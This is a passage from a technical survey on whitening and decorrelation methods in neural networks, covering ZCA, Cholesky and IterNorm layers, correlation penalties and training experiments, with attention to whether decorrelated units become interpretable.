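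Ivanov and colleagues confirmed only in toy models that networks use their full capacity, and even there a few features deviated when they were very rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that the learned shapes change with the training objective and the data, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles instead. In language models, some quantities follow curves and some concepts span several dimensions, so describing each feature as one direction is incomplete. Whitening still cannot separate superposed features, because an invertible linear map from two units to two units cannot produce three separate outputs. A method that separates them needs more outputs than inputs and has to exploit how rarely the features are active, as sparse autoencoders do.

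### Factors that are correlated in the world

A third possible explanation for the correlation of 0.8 is that nothing leaked and each unit tracks one factor cleanly, but the factors themselves are correlated. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of foot length and body height. Let x₁ be foot length and x₂ height, both scaled to variance 1. As before, ZCA replaces the first unit with 1.491x₁ − 0.745x₂, which here has a correlation of 0.894 with foot length and 0.447 with height.

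After whitening, the unit responds directly to height even though its correlation with height has fallen from 0.8, so the correlation alone is a misleading measure of how clean the unit is. For two people with the same foot length whose heights differ by one standard deviation, the original unit gives the same output, while the whitened unit gives outputs that differ by 0.745. The whitened unit responds to height half as strongly as to foot length and in the opposite direction, so it roughly measures whether someone's feet are large for their height.

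Other whitening matrices have the same problem. If two units are linear functions of one factor each, the correlation between the units has the same magnitude as the correlation between their factors. Whitened units are uncorrelated, so each can be a linear function of a single factor only if the factors are uncorrelated too.

Träuble and colleagues proved a related result for generative models, which learn to reproduce the distribution of their training data. These models generate each image from internal numbers called latent variables, which are usually assumed to be independent. If one latent variable controlled foot length and another controlled height, the model would generate many tall people with tiny feet, who don't appear in the data. Under the conditions of the proof, when factors are correlated in the data, a model with independent latent variables can match the data perfectly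 only if its representation is entangled. The training objective therefore favors entangled representations in this case, whereas with independent factors it favors neither entangled nor disentangled ones.

The experiments support this. The team trained the same six kinds of autoencoder that Locatello and colleagues had used, on images in which two factors were correlated, such as object size and viewing angle. When the correlation was strong, one latent variable typically followed the direction in which size and angle rose together, and another followed the perpendicular direction. PCA whitening produces the same pair of axes. On a score that is higher when two factors are harder to separate, size and angle averaged 0.38 at the strongest correlation, against 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. Without the correlation, size and angle scored 0.08. The effect was much smaller on a second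 set of images, at 0.17 against 0.13.

Using 100 labelled images to correct the two entangled variables reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in only one factor often gave perfect disentanglement, even without labels identifying the factor that had changed. Both methods add evidence that is missing from the covariance matrix about what happens when one factor changes and the other does not.

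### The special status of the unit axes

In most networks, the activation function, the nonlinear step that follows a layer's weighted sums, makes the unit axes different from other choices of axes. All of these arguments treat them as interchangeable. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, separately for each unit. It turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating that point by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotation and ReLU therefore don't commute. Cain's exchange of D and D⁻¹ works for any invertible matrix when the next step is linear, but with a ReLU in between, it works in general only if D reorders the units, multiplies them by positive numbers, or does both.

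Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes privileged if something in the architecture treats those axes differently from other directions. They argue that asking whether a single unit is interpretable makes sense only where such axes exist. The activation functions in Bird's *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) change the length of the activation vector but not its direction, so they treat all directions alike. One can rotate a hidden layer of such a network, adjust the neighbouring weights and get the same outputs, so what any one unit responds to depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Whitening such a layer therefore could not make its units interpretable.

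ReLU might favour clean axes. For example, if the two units are cat and car, ReLU turns every −1 into 0, and all four kinds of image still give different outputs. If the units are (cat − car)/√2 and (cat + car)/√2, images with only a car and images with neither object both give (0, 0). A network that has to recognise cars would then do better with the clean axes, and training could push it towards them. But the preference depends on the task and the other parameters. The mixed axes could work better for a task that only requires finding images with both objects. Adding 1.41 to both mixed units before the ReLU would make all their values non-negative, so ReLU would discard no information and the preference would disappear.

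A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) similarly says that elementwise functions make the axes stand out, and that activations may cluster along them as a result. The axes of a whitening layer are privileged in this way when a ReLU acts directly on its outputs, but if another linear map comes first, they have no special role in what the network can compute.

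Proofs about rotation refute any claim that decorrelation alone yields readable units, because one counterexample is enough. They also imply that if the units of a whitened layer turn out to be readable in an experiment, something other than whiteness must have determined the axes, such as the activation function, a sparsity penalty or concept labels. We cannot use the proofs to predict how often trained networks will have readable units, because they establish which solutions are equivalent, not which one training will reach.

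The symmetry argument wrongly predicts how the residual stream behaves in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through linear maps, so its axes should be arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated evidence that the axes are special in practice, and provisionally attributed this to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. The Adam optimiser rescales each parameter's update separately, so it treats the axes differently from other directions even where the architecture does not. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, contrasts this with plain stochastic gradient descent, which treats all directions in the residual stream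 alike.

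## How whitening is built into a network

Each optimiser step changes a network's weights, which changes the activations and their covariance matrix Σ. A whitening layer must therefore estimate Σ and compute a new whitening matrix at every training step, using only the examples in the current mini-batch. Designs differ in how much computation they need, how often they fail numerically, and whether a unit represents the same feature from one batch to the next.

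### The ZCA layer

Huang and colleagues built the first widely used layer of this kind, Decorrelated Batch Normalization (DBN). It replaces a batch normalisation layer and usually sits between a layer's weighted sums and its activation function. For a mini-batch of m examples, each a vector x of d activations, DBN works as follows:

1. Average the m vectors to get the batch mean μ.
2. Average the products (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ and add εI to get Σ.
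3. Decompose Σ into UΛUᵀ, its principal axes and the variances along them.
4. Rotate onto those axes and rescale: x̃ = Λ^(-1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ).
5. Rotate back: x̂ = Ux̃.
6. Multiply each unit by a learned scale γ and add a learned shift β.

The first five steps are ZCA whitening. The sixth comes from batch normalisation, and it leaves the units uncorrelated because it treats each one separately.

A trained network often has to process a single image, which has no batch to supply a mean or a covariance. During training, DBN therefore also keeps running averages of the batch statistics:

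μ_E ← (1 − α)μ_E + αμ, W_E ← (1 − α)W_E + αW.

The running estimates μ_E and W_E start at zero and the identity matrix, respectively, and α sets how quickly they change with new batches. After training, the layer uses μ_E and W_E for every input. This makes it a fixed linear map with a shift, so engineers can fold it into the weights of the preceding layer. The resulting network has the same form as an ordinary one, and any difference in its units comes from the weights learned in training.

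A convolutional layer outputs d channels, each an h × w grid of numbers that records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. DBN treats every position in every image as a separate example, so it rearranges a batch of m images into a table with d rows and m × h × w columns, then whitens the rows. A batch of 64 images with 32 × 32 positions each supplies 65,536 examples, although neighbouring positions resemble each other and so add less information than independent examples would. DBN uses one whitening matrix for all positions, which removes correlations between channels at the same position but does not target correlations between neighbouring positions.

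### Backpropagation and close eigenvalues

Networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how each activation and weight affects it. In a whitening layer, an activation affects the loss in two ways. It changes the output for its own example, and it also changes μ and Σ, which alters the outputs for every other example in the batch. Let X_c be the table of centred activations and G the table of derivatives of the loss with respect to the whitened outputs, with each row's average subtracted. The derivative with respect to the inputs is then

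WᵀG + (2/m)SX_c,

where S is the symmetric part of the derivative of the loss with respect to Σ. The first term covers the direct effect and the second the effect through Σ.

Computing S is the hard part, because DBN obtains W from eigenvectors. If Σ changes by a small amount dΣ, the eigenvector uᵢ changes by

duᵢ = the sum over j ≠ i of [uⱼᵀ dΣ uᵢ / (λᵢ − λⱼ)] uⱼ.

The backward pass contains the factor 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) for every pair of eigenvalues, and this factor grows without limit as the two eigenvalues approach each other. When they are equal, the activations have the same variance in every direction within the plane of the two eigenvectors, so a tiny change in the data can rotate those eigenvectors by a large angle.

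For ZCA, the problem lies in the method of calculation. Rotating back cancels the arbitrary turn of the axes, so the whitening matrix itself changes smoothly. Measured along the eigenvectors, its change is

dWᵢⱼ = −dΣᵢⱼ / [√λᵢ √λⱼ (√λᵢ + √λⱼ)],

which contains no difference of eigenvalues. But a program that goes through the eigenvectors multiplies 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) by another quantity that is almost zero, and rounding errors can swamp the product. With eigenvalues of 1 and 1.000001, the factor is about a million in size, while single-precision arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. Adding ε to Σ doesn't help here, because it raises both eigenvalues by the same amount.

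Close eigenvalues are common in practice, both when activations are already nearly white and when a batch has too few examples, which leaves many eigenvalues at exactly ε. Blanchette and Laganière, who independently derived almost the same layer, capped the size of the factor at 10¹² and replaced it with zero if it became infinite. In some versions they also set a minimum eigenvalue, which helped because eigenvalues raised to the same minimum have a factor of zero. They warned that their good results with ZCA might not carry over to single precision.

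### Stochastic axis swapping

Skipping step 5 would save a matrix multiplication and give PCA whitening. However, Huang and colleagues found that networks hardly train with PCA whitening, which they attributed to a problem they called stochastic axis swapping.

Suppose two units are uncorrelated, with variances of 1.1 and 1.0 in one batch and 1.0 and 1.1 in the next. PCA whitening sorts its outputs by variance, so its first output carries the first unit in one batch and the second unit in the next. The weights applied to the first output then receive a different signal. ZCA whitening rotates back to the original axes, so its first output carries the first unit both times. The same problem with PCA whitening occurs whenever the rotation matrices of two batches differ by a reordering of their axes.

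Fixing the order and signs of the eigenvectors does not stop the axes from swapping, because the eigenvalues change order. In a test on handwritten digits, a four-layer network with PCA whitening did about as badly as random guessing, while one with ZCA whitening trained faster than one with no whitening. Each step used the whole training set, so changes in the weights were enough to disturb the axes without any sampling noise. Blanchette and Laganière also tried PCA whitening on photographs of house numbers, and learning started extremely slowly and then stopped.

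Larger batches do not solve this problem. In *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured how much the output for a fixed example varied when they changed the rest of its batch. With PCA whitening, the variation stayed almost the same as the batch size increased from 128 to 4,096 examples. A unit that represents different directions in successive batches cannot acquire a stable meaning, so batchwise PCA whitening is unsuitable for making units interpretable, regardless of the features.

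### Whitening in groups

A full covariance matrix for 512 units contains 130,816 distinct covariances, and a small batch gives poor estimates of them. DBN therefore usually divides the units into groups and whitens each group separately. With one unit per group, DBN reduces to batch normalisation. Huang and colleagues used groups of 16 in most of their experiments.

Grouping also saves computation. Full whitening of d units takes on the order of d² × max(m, d) operations, where m is the number of examples, with each position counted as an example. Whitening in groups of k units takes on the order of mdk operations if k is smaller than m. The eigendecomposition of a d × d matrix takes about d³ operations, so replacing one 512 × 512 matrix with 32 matrices of size 16 × 16 reduces the eigendecomposition work by a factor of 1,024.

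The actual running times were less favourable, because the software processed the groups one after another and left the graphics processor (GPU) mostly idle. For a network with the VGG-A architecture, a standard convolutional image classifier, one pass through the training data took 164 seconds with batch normalisation and 467 seconds with DBN in groups of 16. Groups of 64 took 297 seconds, and whitening all 512 units together took 1,004. In residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry a layer's output past later layers, DBN replaced only the first normalisation layer, leaving most layers without whitening. This change raised the time for a 56-layer network from 70 to 87 seconds.

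Grouping also limits how much whitening can help with interpretation. With 512 units in groups of 16, only 3,840 of the 130,816 pairs of units (2.9%) fall within a group, and the layer does not decorrelate the rest. Two near-duplicate units become uncorrelated only if they share a group, which depends on their usually arbitrary positions in the layer.

### Newton's iteration

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, replaced the eigendecomposition with repeated matrix multiplication, which GPUs do well. Their method, IterNorm, approximates the ZCA matrix with Newton's method, a standard way to solve equations by successive corrections. For a single number a, the aim is to find p = 1/√a. Applying Newton's method to the equation 1/p² − a = 0 gives the rule

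p ← ½(3p − p³a).

IterNorm applies the same rule to matrices. It first divides Σ by its trace, the sum of the units' variances, which guarantees that no eigenvalue exceeds 1 and that the iteration converges if Σ is invertible. It then starts from P₀ = I and repeats

Pₖ = ½(3Pₖ₋₁ − Pₖ₋₁³Σ_N), where Σ_N = Σ/tr(Σ).

After T steps, the whitening matrix is P_T/√tr(Σ). The standard choice is T = 5.

In the example of two units with a correlation of 0.8, the variances along the principal axes are 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing by the trace gives 0.9 and 0.1. On the axis with the larger variance, the output variance is 0.99 after one step, close to the target of 1. On the other axis, it is 0.21 after one step, 0.69 after three and 0.99 after five. The correlation between the two outputs falls from 0.8 to 0.65 after one step, 0.19 after three and 0.003 after five.

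Axes with very little variance take much longer, since each step stretches the data along them by at most a factor of 1.5. For the near-duplicate units with a correlation of 0.9998, the output variance along the axis of their difference is only 0.006 after five steps, and the outputs still have a correlation of 0.99. Stopping early therefore has an effect similar to that of ε. It avoids magnifying noise, but it also fails to separate near-duplicate units, which was one of the reasons for whitening hidden layers.

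Wide layers get less whitening as well, because dividing by the trace makes every eigenvalue small. If all axes of a layer have the same variance, the output variance after five steps is 0.59 with 64 axes and 0.20 with 256. The learned scale γ can restore the size of the outputs, but axes with different variances will have been whitened by different amounts. *Improving Generalization of Batch Whitening by Convolutional Unit Optimization* (2021) points out that smaller groups and fewer iterations both reduce batch noise but weaken the whitening, and that the best balance is hard to find.

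Backpropagation goes through the T steps in reverse. By the product rule, a small change dP at one step changes the next matrix by

(3/2)dP − ½(dP P²Σ_N + P dP PΣ_N + P² dP Σ_N),

plus a term for the change in Σ_N. The calculation needs only multiplication and addition, apart from dividing by the trace, so the factor 1/(λᵢ − λⱼ) never appears. The iteration itself costs about Td³ operations. In timings for 64 channels, IterNorm with five steps took 7.4 milliseconds and DBN 15.9, while an optimised 3 × 3 convolution took 5.7. For 128 channels, the times were 13.9, 35.0 and 13.6.

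A variant of the iteration updates two matrices together, one approaching the square root of Σ and the other approaching the inverse of that square root. *AdaWCT* (2022), which uses whitening to control the style of generated images, found that this variant works well only if the entries of Σ are not too large. Otherwise, the final rescaling magnifies the remaining error, so the method rescales the activations before iterating. *SWAN* (2024) uses the same pair of updates to whiten gradients instead of activations when training language models. It also proposes an approximation that keeps only the diagonals of some of the matrices, which reduces the computation for a matrix with m rows from order m³ to order m².

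### Cholesky layers

A Cholesky layer uses the same batch mean and covariance but factorises Σ into LLᵀ, where L is zero above the diagonal. The whitened activations z satisfy Lz = x − μ. The layer can solve this system from the top down, one unit at a time. For the two units with a correlation of 0.8 and a mean of zero, L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = (x₂ − 0.8z₁)/0.6.

The derivative also avoids eigenvectors. Differentiating Σ = LLᵀ and multiplying by L⁻¹ on the left and (Lᵀ)⁻¹ on the right gives

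L⁻¹ dΣ (Lᵀ)⁻¹ = L⁻¹dL + (L⁻¹dL)ᵀ.

The first term on the right is zero above the diagonal and the second is zero below it. To find L⁻¹dL, one can therefore take the left-hand side, keep the part below the diagonal and halve the diagonal itself. If Φ stands for that operation, the whitening matrix W = L⁻¹ changes by

dW = −Φ(W dΣ Wᵀ)W.

Equal eigenvalues cause no difficulty in this formula, although near-duplicate units still do, because they bring a diagonal entry of L close to zero.

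Siarohin, Sangineto and Sebe (2018) used this method for image generators in *Whitening and Coloring batch transform for GANs*. In a GAN (generative adversarial network), a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Training the two networks together is often unstable, and the team hoped full whitening would stabilize it. They first blended the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, Σ = (1 − ε)Σ̂ + εI, then computed L and inverted it. They placed the layer before every convolution in the generator and left the second network unchanged.

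"Whitening and Coloring Batch Transform for GANs" follows whitening with a colouring step, y = Γx̂ + β, where the network learns the full d × d matrix Γ. This matrix can mix all the units, whereas batch normalisation learns one scale per unit. For generators that take a class label such as "cat", the paper adds a further colouring matrix for each class. Colouring restores the flexibility that whitening removes, and the paper's generators did much worse without it.

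Colouring undoes the benefit of whitening for interpretation. The coloured activations have covariance matrix ΓΓᵀ, where Γ is the colouring matrix, so they can have any correlations. The whitened units before colouring have arbitrary axes, because replacing the whitening matrix W by QW and Γ by ΓQᵀ leaves the output unchanged for any rotation Q. A finished generator can therefore produce exactly the same images with ZCA or Cholesky whitening, given suitable colouring matrices.

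Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, whitened only the final output of a network that learned from unlabelled images. Their method, W-MSE, makes two or more altered versions of each image by cropping it or changing its colours. An encoder and a small additional network turn each version into an embedding, a vector of 64 or 128 numbers in most of their tests. W-MSE then applies Cholesky whitening to the embeddings, scales them to length 1, and minimises the squared distance between embeddings of the same image. Whitening prevents the network from reducing this loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding, because every whitened output must have variance 1.

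Batch normalisation also fixes the variances, but it allows all the outputs to carry the same feature. When Ermolov and colleagues used it in place of whitening, the loss reached zero after 50 passes through the data, and the learned features were poor. This is clear evidence that decorrelation can prevent duplication. They also suggest that decorrelation encourages different outputs to represent different semantic content, which is a stronger claim. Any rotation of the whitened embeddings would give the same loss, so the loss cannot favour outputs that each have one meaning. After training, the team also discarded the small additional network and used the encoder's unwhitened output.

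To reduce noise in the whitening matrix, W-MSE splits each batch into sub-batches with twice as many examples as the embedding has dimensions, and computes a separate matrix for each. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out that versions of the same image must also go into different sub-batches. The method can repeat the split with a new random order and average the losses.

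### ZCA and Cholesky in practice

Which method is faster depends on the software. In a 2020 study, Huang and colleagues timed each training step of a 16-convolution VGG network in PyTorch, a standard programming library. The table gives seconds per step.

| Method | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 | All 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| IterNorm | 0.624 | 0.192 | 0.106 |
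| ZCA | 2.245 | 0.906 | 0.512 |
| Cholesky | 9.800 | 2.391 | 0.793 |

In TensorFlow, another library, Cholesky whitening was by contrast faster than ZCA. One image generator took 0.894 seconds per step with ZCA on a GPU and 0.038 with Cholesky. Moving the whitening to the CPU cut the time to 0.036 seconds for both. Siarohin and colleagues, also using TensorFlow, found that their Cholesky whitening ran more than 11 times as fast as ZCA. These comparisons date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly measure how well each library handled matrix factorisation on a GPU, so they don't establish that either method is inherently faster.

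Cholesky's firmer advantage is numerical stability. In the VGG experiments, ZCA trained with groups of 16 units but failed with every larger group, while Cholesky whitening of all the units never failed. When Siarohin and colleagues trained their generator with ZCA three times, two runs collapsed and produced only uniform grey images, which they attributed to close eigenvalues. Colouring lets both methods represent the same finished generators, so the cause must lie in training, and the eigenvalue factor is a plausible explanation. IterNorm also avoids that factor and keeps ZCA's symmetry, so the instability is no reason to give up ZCA itself.

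The 2020 study measured noise as the average distance between an example's whitened output in a particular batch and its mean output over many batches. Batch normalisation had the least noise, followed by ZCA, Cholesky and PCA whitening. The noise grew with the number of units, and for ZCA and Cholesky, whitening in smaller groups reduced it. Huang and colleagues suspected that ZCA is less noisy than the other two whitening methods because it changes the activations least.

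A simple case supports this. Suppose the units are independent and have variance 1. In a batch of m examples, the estimated covariance of two units differs from zero by a random error e, typically about 1/√m in size. ZCA subtracts about e/2 times each unit from the other, so the squared errors add up to e²/2. Cholesky whitening subtracts e times the earlier unit from the later one, for a squared error of e². Summed over all pairs in a group of d units, the noise from estimated correlations is about (d − 1)/(4m) of the signal's variance for ZCA and twice that for Cholesky. With 1,024 examples, the noise from ZCA is 0.4% of the signal's variance for groups of 16 units and 3.1% for groups of 128.

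IterNorm can have less noise than batch normalisation when the group is large and there are few iterations. Part of this advantage may not be real, because noise is measured as an absolute distance and IterNorm's outputs are smaller. As calculated above, five iterations can leave a group of 256 units with an output variance of only 0.20.

It also matters which matrix the running average is taken over. DBN averages the whitening matrices W, whereas Siarohin and colleagues averaged the covariance matrices and computed W once, after training. These methods can give different results. For example, if a unit's variance is 0.5 in half the batches and 1.5 in the other half, its average variance is 1, and the correct multiplier is 1. The average of the two multipliers 1/√0.5 and 1/√1.5 is 1.12, which makes the output variance 1.24. The 2020 study found that averaging the covariance matrices worked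 better, particularly with many units and small batches. The gap was largest for PCA whitening, as expected if the axes are in different orders in the matrices being averaged.

The unit order matters only for Cholesky layers. The last unit loses everything that the others predict and picks up the most noise, since its output depends on the most estimated covariances. Blanchette and Laganière also tested a version that, for numerical reasons, chooses the order from each batch's covariance matrix. As written, their algorithm leaves the outputs in the chosen order, so if the order changes in the next batch, a unit could move to a different output, much as in axis swapping.

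ZCA thus gives each output the clearest link to one original unit, and IterNorm approximates ZCA with less computation. Cholesky layers suit cases where full whitening must not fail and the identity of single units does not matter, such as a generator with colouring or W-MSE.

### Penalties on correlation

A network can also learn to decorrelate its units without any extra layer, if the training loss contains a penalty for correlation. The DeCov loss, which Cogswell and colleagues introduced to reduce overfitting, adds up the squared covariances. If C is the covariance matrix of a layer's activations in the batch, the penalty is

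½(‖C‖² − ‖diag(C)‖²),

where ‖C‖² is the sum of all squared entries and ‖diag(C)‖² the sum of those on the diagonal. This equals the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all pairs of units. For the two units with a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.64.

A network can lower this penalty without decorrelating its units. If it halves both units' activations, their covariance falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the penalty from 0.64 to 0.04, but their correlation is still 0.8. The next layer can compensate by doubling its weights.

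Two later methods close this loophole. Like W-MSE, they train on pairs of altered versions of the same image. Barlow Twins, which takes its name from Horace Barlow's work on redundancy, uses the table R of correlations between the outputs for the first version and those for the second. Its loss is

the sum over i of (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ × the sum over i ≠ j of Rᵢⱼ².

The first sum makes each output agree across the two versions, and the second discourages different outputs from carrying the same signal. The weight λ balances the two sums. Correlations do not depend on scale, so shrinking the outputs does not lower the loss.

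VICReg uses covariances but adds a separate term to keep the variances up. For embeddings Z and Z′ of the two versions, the loss is

a × (mean squared distance between Z and Z′) + b[v(Z) + v(Z′)] + c[k(Z) + k(Z′)],

with constants a, b and c. The variance term v(Z) is the average over the d outputs of max(0, 1 − √(variance + ε)), so it penalises any output whose standard deviation falls clearly below 1. The covariance term k(Z) is the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over all i ≠ j, divided by d.

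Penalties need no eigendecomposition or matrix inverse, and they add nothing to the finished network. But training balances them against the rest of the loss, so some correlation usually remains. Huang and colleagues note that DeCov often slows training, probably because the activations become decorrelated only late in the process. Like whitening layers, penalties can also leave features mixed. DeCov doesn't penalize the units cat + car and cat − car from the earlier example, because their covariance is zero.

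### Slowly updated matrices

A third approach keeps a decorrelating matrix between batches and updates it gradually. Natural Neural Networks, a method by Desjardins and colleagues, whiten the inputs h of a layer before its weights act on them:

y = f(VW(h − c) + b).

Here c is an estimated mean, W an estimated whitening matrix, V the layer's weights, b a shift and f the activation function. Periodically, the method computes a new whitening matrix W′, replaces V by VWW′⁻¹ and adjusts b to account for the new mean. This leaves the layer's output unchanged and changes only the coordinates in which the optimiser adjusts the weights. If two whitened axes swap places, the weights move with them, which avoids the damage that swapping does in a batchwise layer.

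In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, the interval between updates ranged from 20 to 500 training steps. Updating less often saves computation, but the matrix becomes out of date as the activations change, so the current batch is only approximately white. The method also treats c and W as constants during backpropagation, so the gradient omits the term that runs through Σ. Huang and colleagues warn that this can make training unstable, especially in very deep networks.

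Decorrelated backpropagation updates its matrix by a simple local rule. Each layer multiplies its inputs h by a matrix R, which starts as the identity, and passes the result x = Rh to the ordinary weights. If C is now the covariance matrix of x with its diagonal set to zero, the rule is

R ← R − ηCR,

where η is a small step size. The rule stops changing R once all the covariances are zero, and an additional term can push the variances towards 1. In the two-unit example, one step with η = 0.1 turns the first output into x₁ − 0.08x₂ and the second into x₂ − 0.08x₁, which lowers their correlation from 0.80 to 0.73. With further steps, R approaches the ZCA matrix apart from a common scale factor. This depends on the symmetry of the example, and for other covariance matrices the rule can end at a different decorrelating matrix. It requires neither an eigendecomposition nor an inverse, but it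 has to keep pace with weights that are changing at the same time.

### Position relative to the nonlinearity

DBN usually whitens just before the ReLU, which then acts on each whitened axis separately. Huang and colleagues also tested whitening after the nonlinearity. Blanchette and Laganière placed their layers after the ReLU, so the next convolution mixes the whitened units before they reach another nonlinearity.

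Whitening before the ReLU also has a drawback, because the ReLU can make uncorrelated units correlated again. Take the earlier uncorrelated pair x and y = x², where x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. After centring and a ReLU, x gives 0, 0 and 1, while y gives ⅓, 0 and ⅓, so their correlation is now 0.5. A designer therefore has to choose between uncorrelated units whose axes affect the ReLU's output and uncorrelated signals for the next layer. Siarohin and colleagues get neither, because they put colouring between the whitening and the ReLU.

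The table shows the usual position of each method.

| Method | How it removes correlation | Usual position | Does a nonlinearity act directly on the decorrelated units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBN | ZCA by eigendecomposition, usually in groups | Between weighted sums and ReLU | Yes, after a separate scale and shift for each unit |
| IterNorm | Approximate ZCA by Newton's iteration | Same as DBN | Yes, as with DBN |
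| Siarohin and colleagues | Cholesky whitening, then colouring | Before the ReLU | No, colouring mixes the units first |
| Blanchette and Laganière | ZCA or Cholesky whitening | After the ReLU | No, the next convolution mixes the units first |
| W-MSE | Cholesky whitening | Final embedding | No, only scaling to length 1 follows |
| DeCov | Penalty on covariances | Activations of chosen hidden layers | Depends on the layer |
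| Barlow Twins and VICReg | Penalty on correlations or covariances | Final embedding | No, the loss follows |
| Natural Neural Networks | Whitening matrix with occasional updates | After one layer's nonlinearity, before the next layer's weights | No, the weights mix the units first |
| Decorrelated backpropagation | Decorrelating matrix with small, regular updates | Same as Natural Neural Networks | No, the weights mix the units first |

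## Training experiments: effects on learning speed, accuracy and generalisation

Most experiments with decorrelation measure how quickly a network learns and how well it classifies new images, and few look at single units. The results are still relevant to interpretation, because decorrelation changes which features a network learns, and few people would accept an interpretable network that performs much worse.

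### Whitened image patches

Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, tested whether whitening an image changes the features that simple methods find in it. They learned features from small patches of images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, without using the class labels. They ran four learning methods on both raw and ZCA-whitened patches: k-means clustering, Gaussian mixtures, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network of binary hidden units that models the distribution of its inputs. They then computed the features at every position of each image, added them up within each quarter of the image, and trained a linear classifier on the totals.

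K-means groups the patches and uses each group's average as a filter. On whitened patches, it learned sharply localised filters, very similar in appearance to the edge detectors learned by the autoencoder and the RBM. Those two methods also learned localised edge filters from raw patches, though these were less clear.

Both clustering methods needed whitening to reach high accuracy, but its effect on the autoencoder and the RBM was ambiguous. An RBM with 100 features gained a good deal from whitening, but the advantage disappeared with more features. The paper's introduction claims that whitening helped every method, which is more than these measurements show. In the final tests, all on whitened patches with 1,600 features, k-means reached 77.9%, the autoencoder 73.4% and the RBM 72.4%. The k-means score also depended on a soft code, in which a feature is active whenever a patch is closer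 than average to that group's centre. Assigning each patch to a single group gave only 68.6%.

K-means probably gains so much from whitening because it compares patches by distance. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the distance between two raw patches mostly reflects broad areas of light and dark. Whitening equalises the variance in all directions, which gives fine detail as much weight as broad contrast. The squared distance between patches x and y becomes (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y). This is the same for every whitening matrix, so the improvement doesn't depend on ZCA's choice of axes, and k-means would form the same groups after PCA or Cholesky whitening if it started from the same patches.

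### Why training gets faster

The same equalising explains most of the gain in speed. When a single linear unit learns two weights by gradient descent on half the mean squared error, the gradient is Σe, where e is the difference between the current weights and the best ones. A step of size η therefore multiplies the part of e along a principal axis with variance λ by 1 − ηλ.

For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.8, the variances along the principal axes are 1.8 and 0.2. The best step size is 1, which multiplies the error along these axes by −0.8 and 0.8 at each step, so 11% of the error is left after ten steps. If the inputs are white, both variances are 1 and a single step removes the whole error. Batch normalisation wouldn't help here, because both inputs already have variance 1.

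*Correlations Are Ruining Your Gradient Descent* (Ahmad, 2024) extends this argument to hidden layers. Natural gradient descent corrects each step for the skew of the loss surface, in part by multiplying a layer's gradient by the inverse of its input correlation matrix. Decorrelating the inputs brings ordinary gradient descent closer to natural gradient descent. In Ahmad's tests, decorrelation sped up training in fairly shallow networks. It also greatly improved feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights. In a fully connected network, feedback alignment with decorrelation was more accurate than backpropagation.

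### Whitening layers in image classifiers

Huang and colleagues compared their ZCA layer, DBN, with batch normalisation in several kinds of network. To study group size, they trained a fully connected network with 128 units per hidden layer to recognise 68 people from 11,554 photographs, in batches of 256. Training was noticeably slower with groups of 1 or 128 than with intermediate sizes such as 16. Groups of 1 remove no correlation, and a group of 128 requires estimating 8,128 covariances from only 256 examples.

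In a VGG-A network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing batch normalisation with decorrelated batch normalisation (DBN), using groups of 16, lowered the test error by 0.38 to 1.44 percentage points. This range covers four set-ups, which differed in the optimiser, activation function or layer position.

The residual networks had only one decorrelated batch normalisation (DBN) module, before the first residual block, and kept batch normalisation elsewhere. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

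| Network | Data | Batch normalisation only | With one DBN module |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 7.94% | 7.77% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 7.21% | 6.49% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 30.21% | 29.87% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 24.87% | 24.29% |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 22.54% | 22.17% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs. The largest gain, 0.72 percentage points for ResNet-56, is partly due to the baseline. The original ResNet paper reported an error of 6.97% for the same network from a single run, and the gain over that figure would be 0.48 points. In a wider network with 40 layers, the error fell only from 3.80% to 3.74%, less than the spread between runs.

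Huang and colleagues call the version in the table "DBN-scale-L1". "Scale" means that the module learns a scale for each unit, and "L1" means that the module is at the start of the network, not that it uses an L1 activation penalty. Since the module whitens only one layer, these 2018 results provide little evidence about networks in which every layer is decorrelated.

### Decorrelated backpropagation on ImageNet

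Dalm, Offergeld and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Deep Learning with Decorrelated Backpropagation*, decorrelated every layer. Their method treats each image patch that goes into a convolution as one input vector, so unlike DBN it also removes correlations between neighbouring positions. They trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet from three random starts, using ordinary backpropagation, decorrelation alone, and decorrelation with an extra term that pushes the variances towards 1.

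| Method | Best test accuracy | Passes through the data | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
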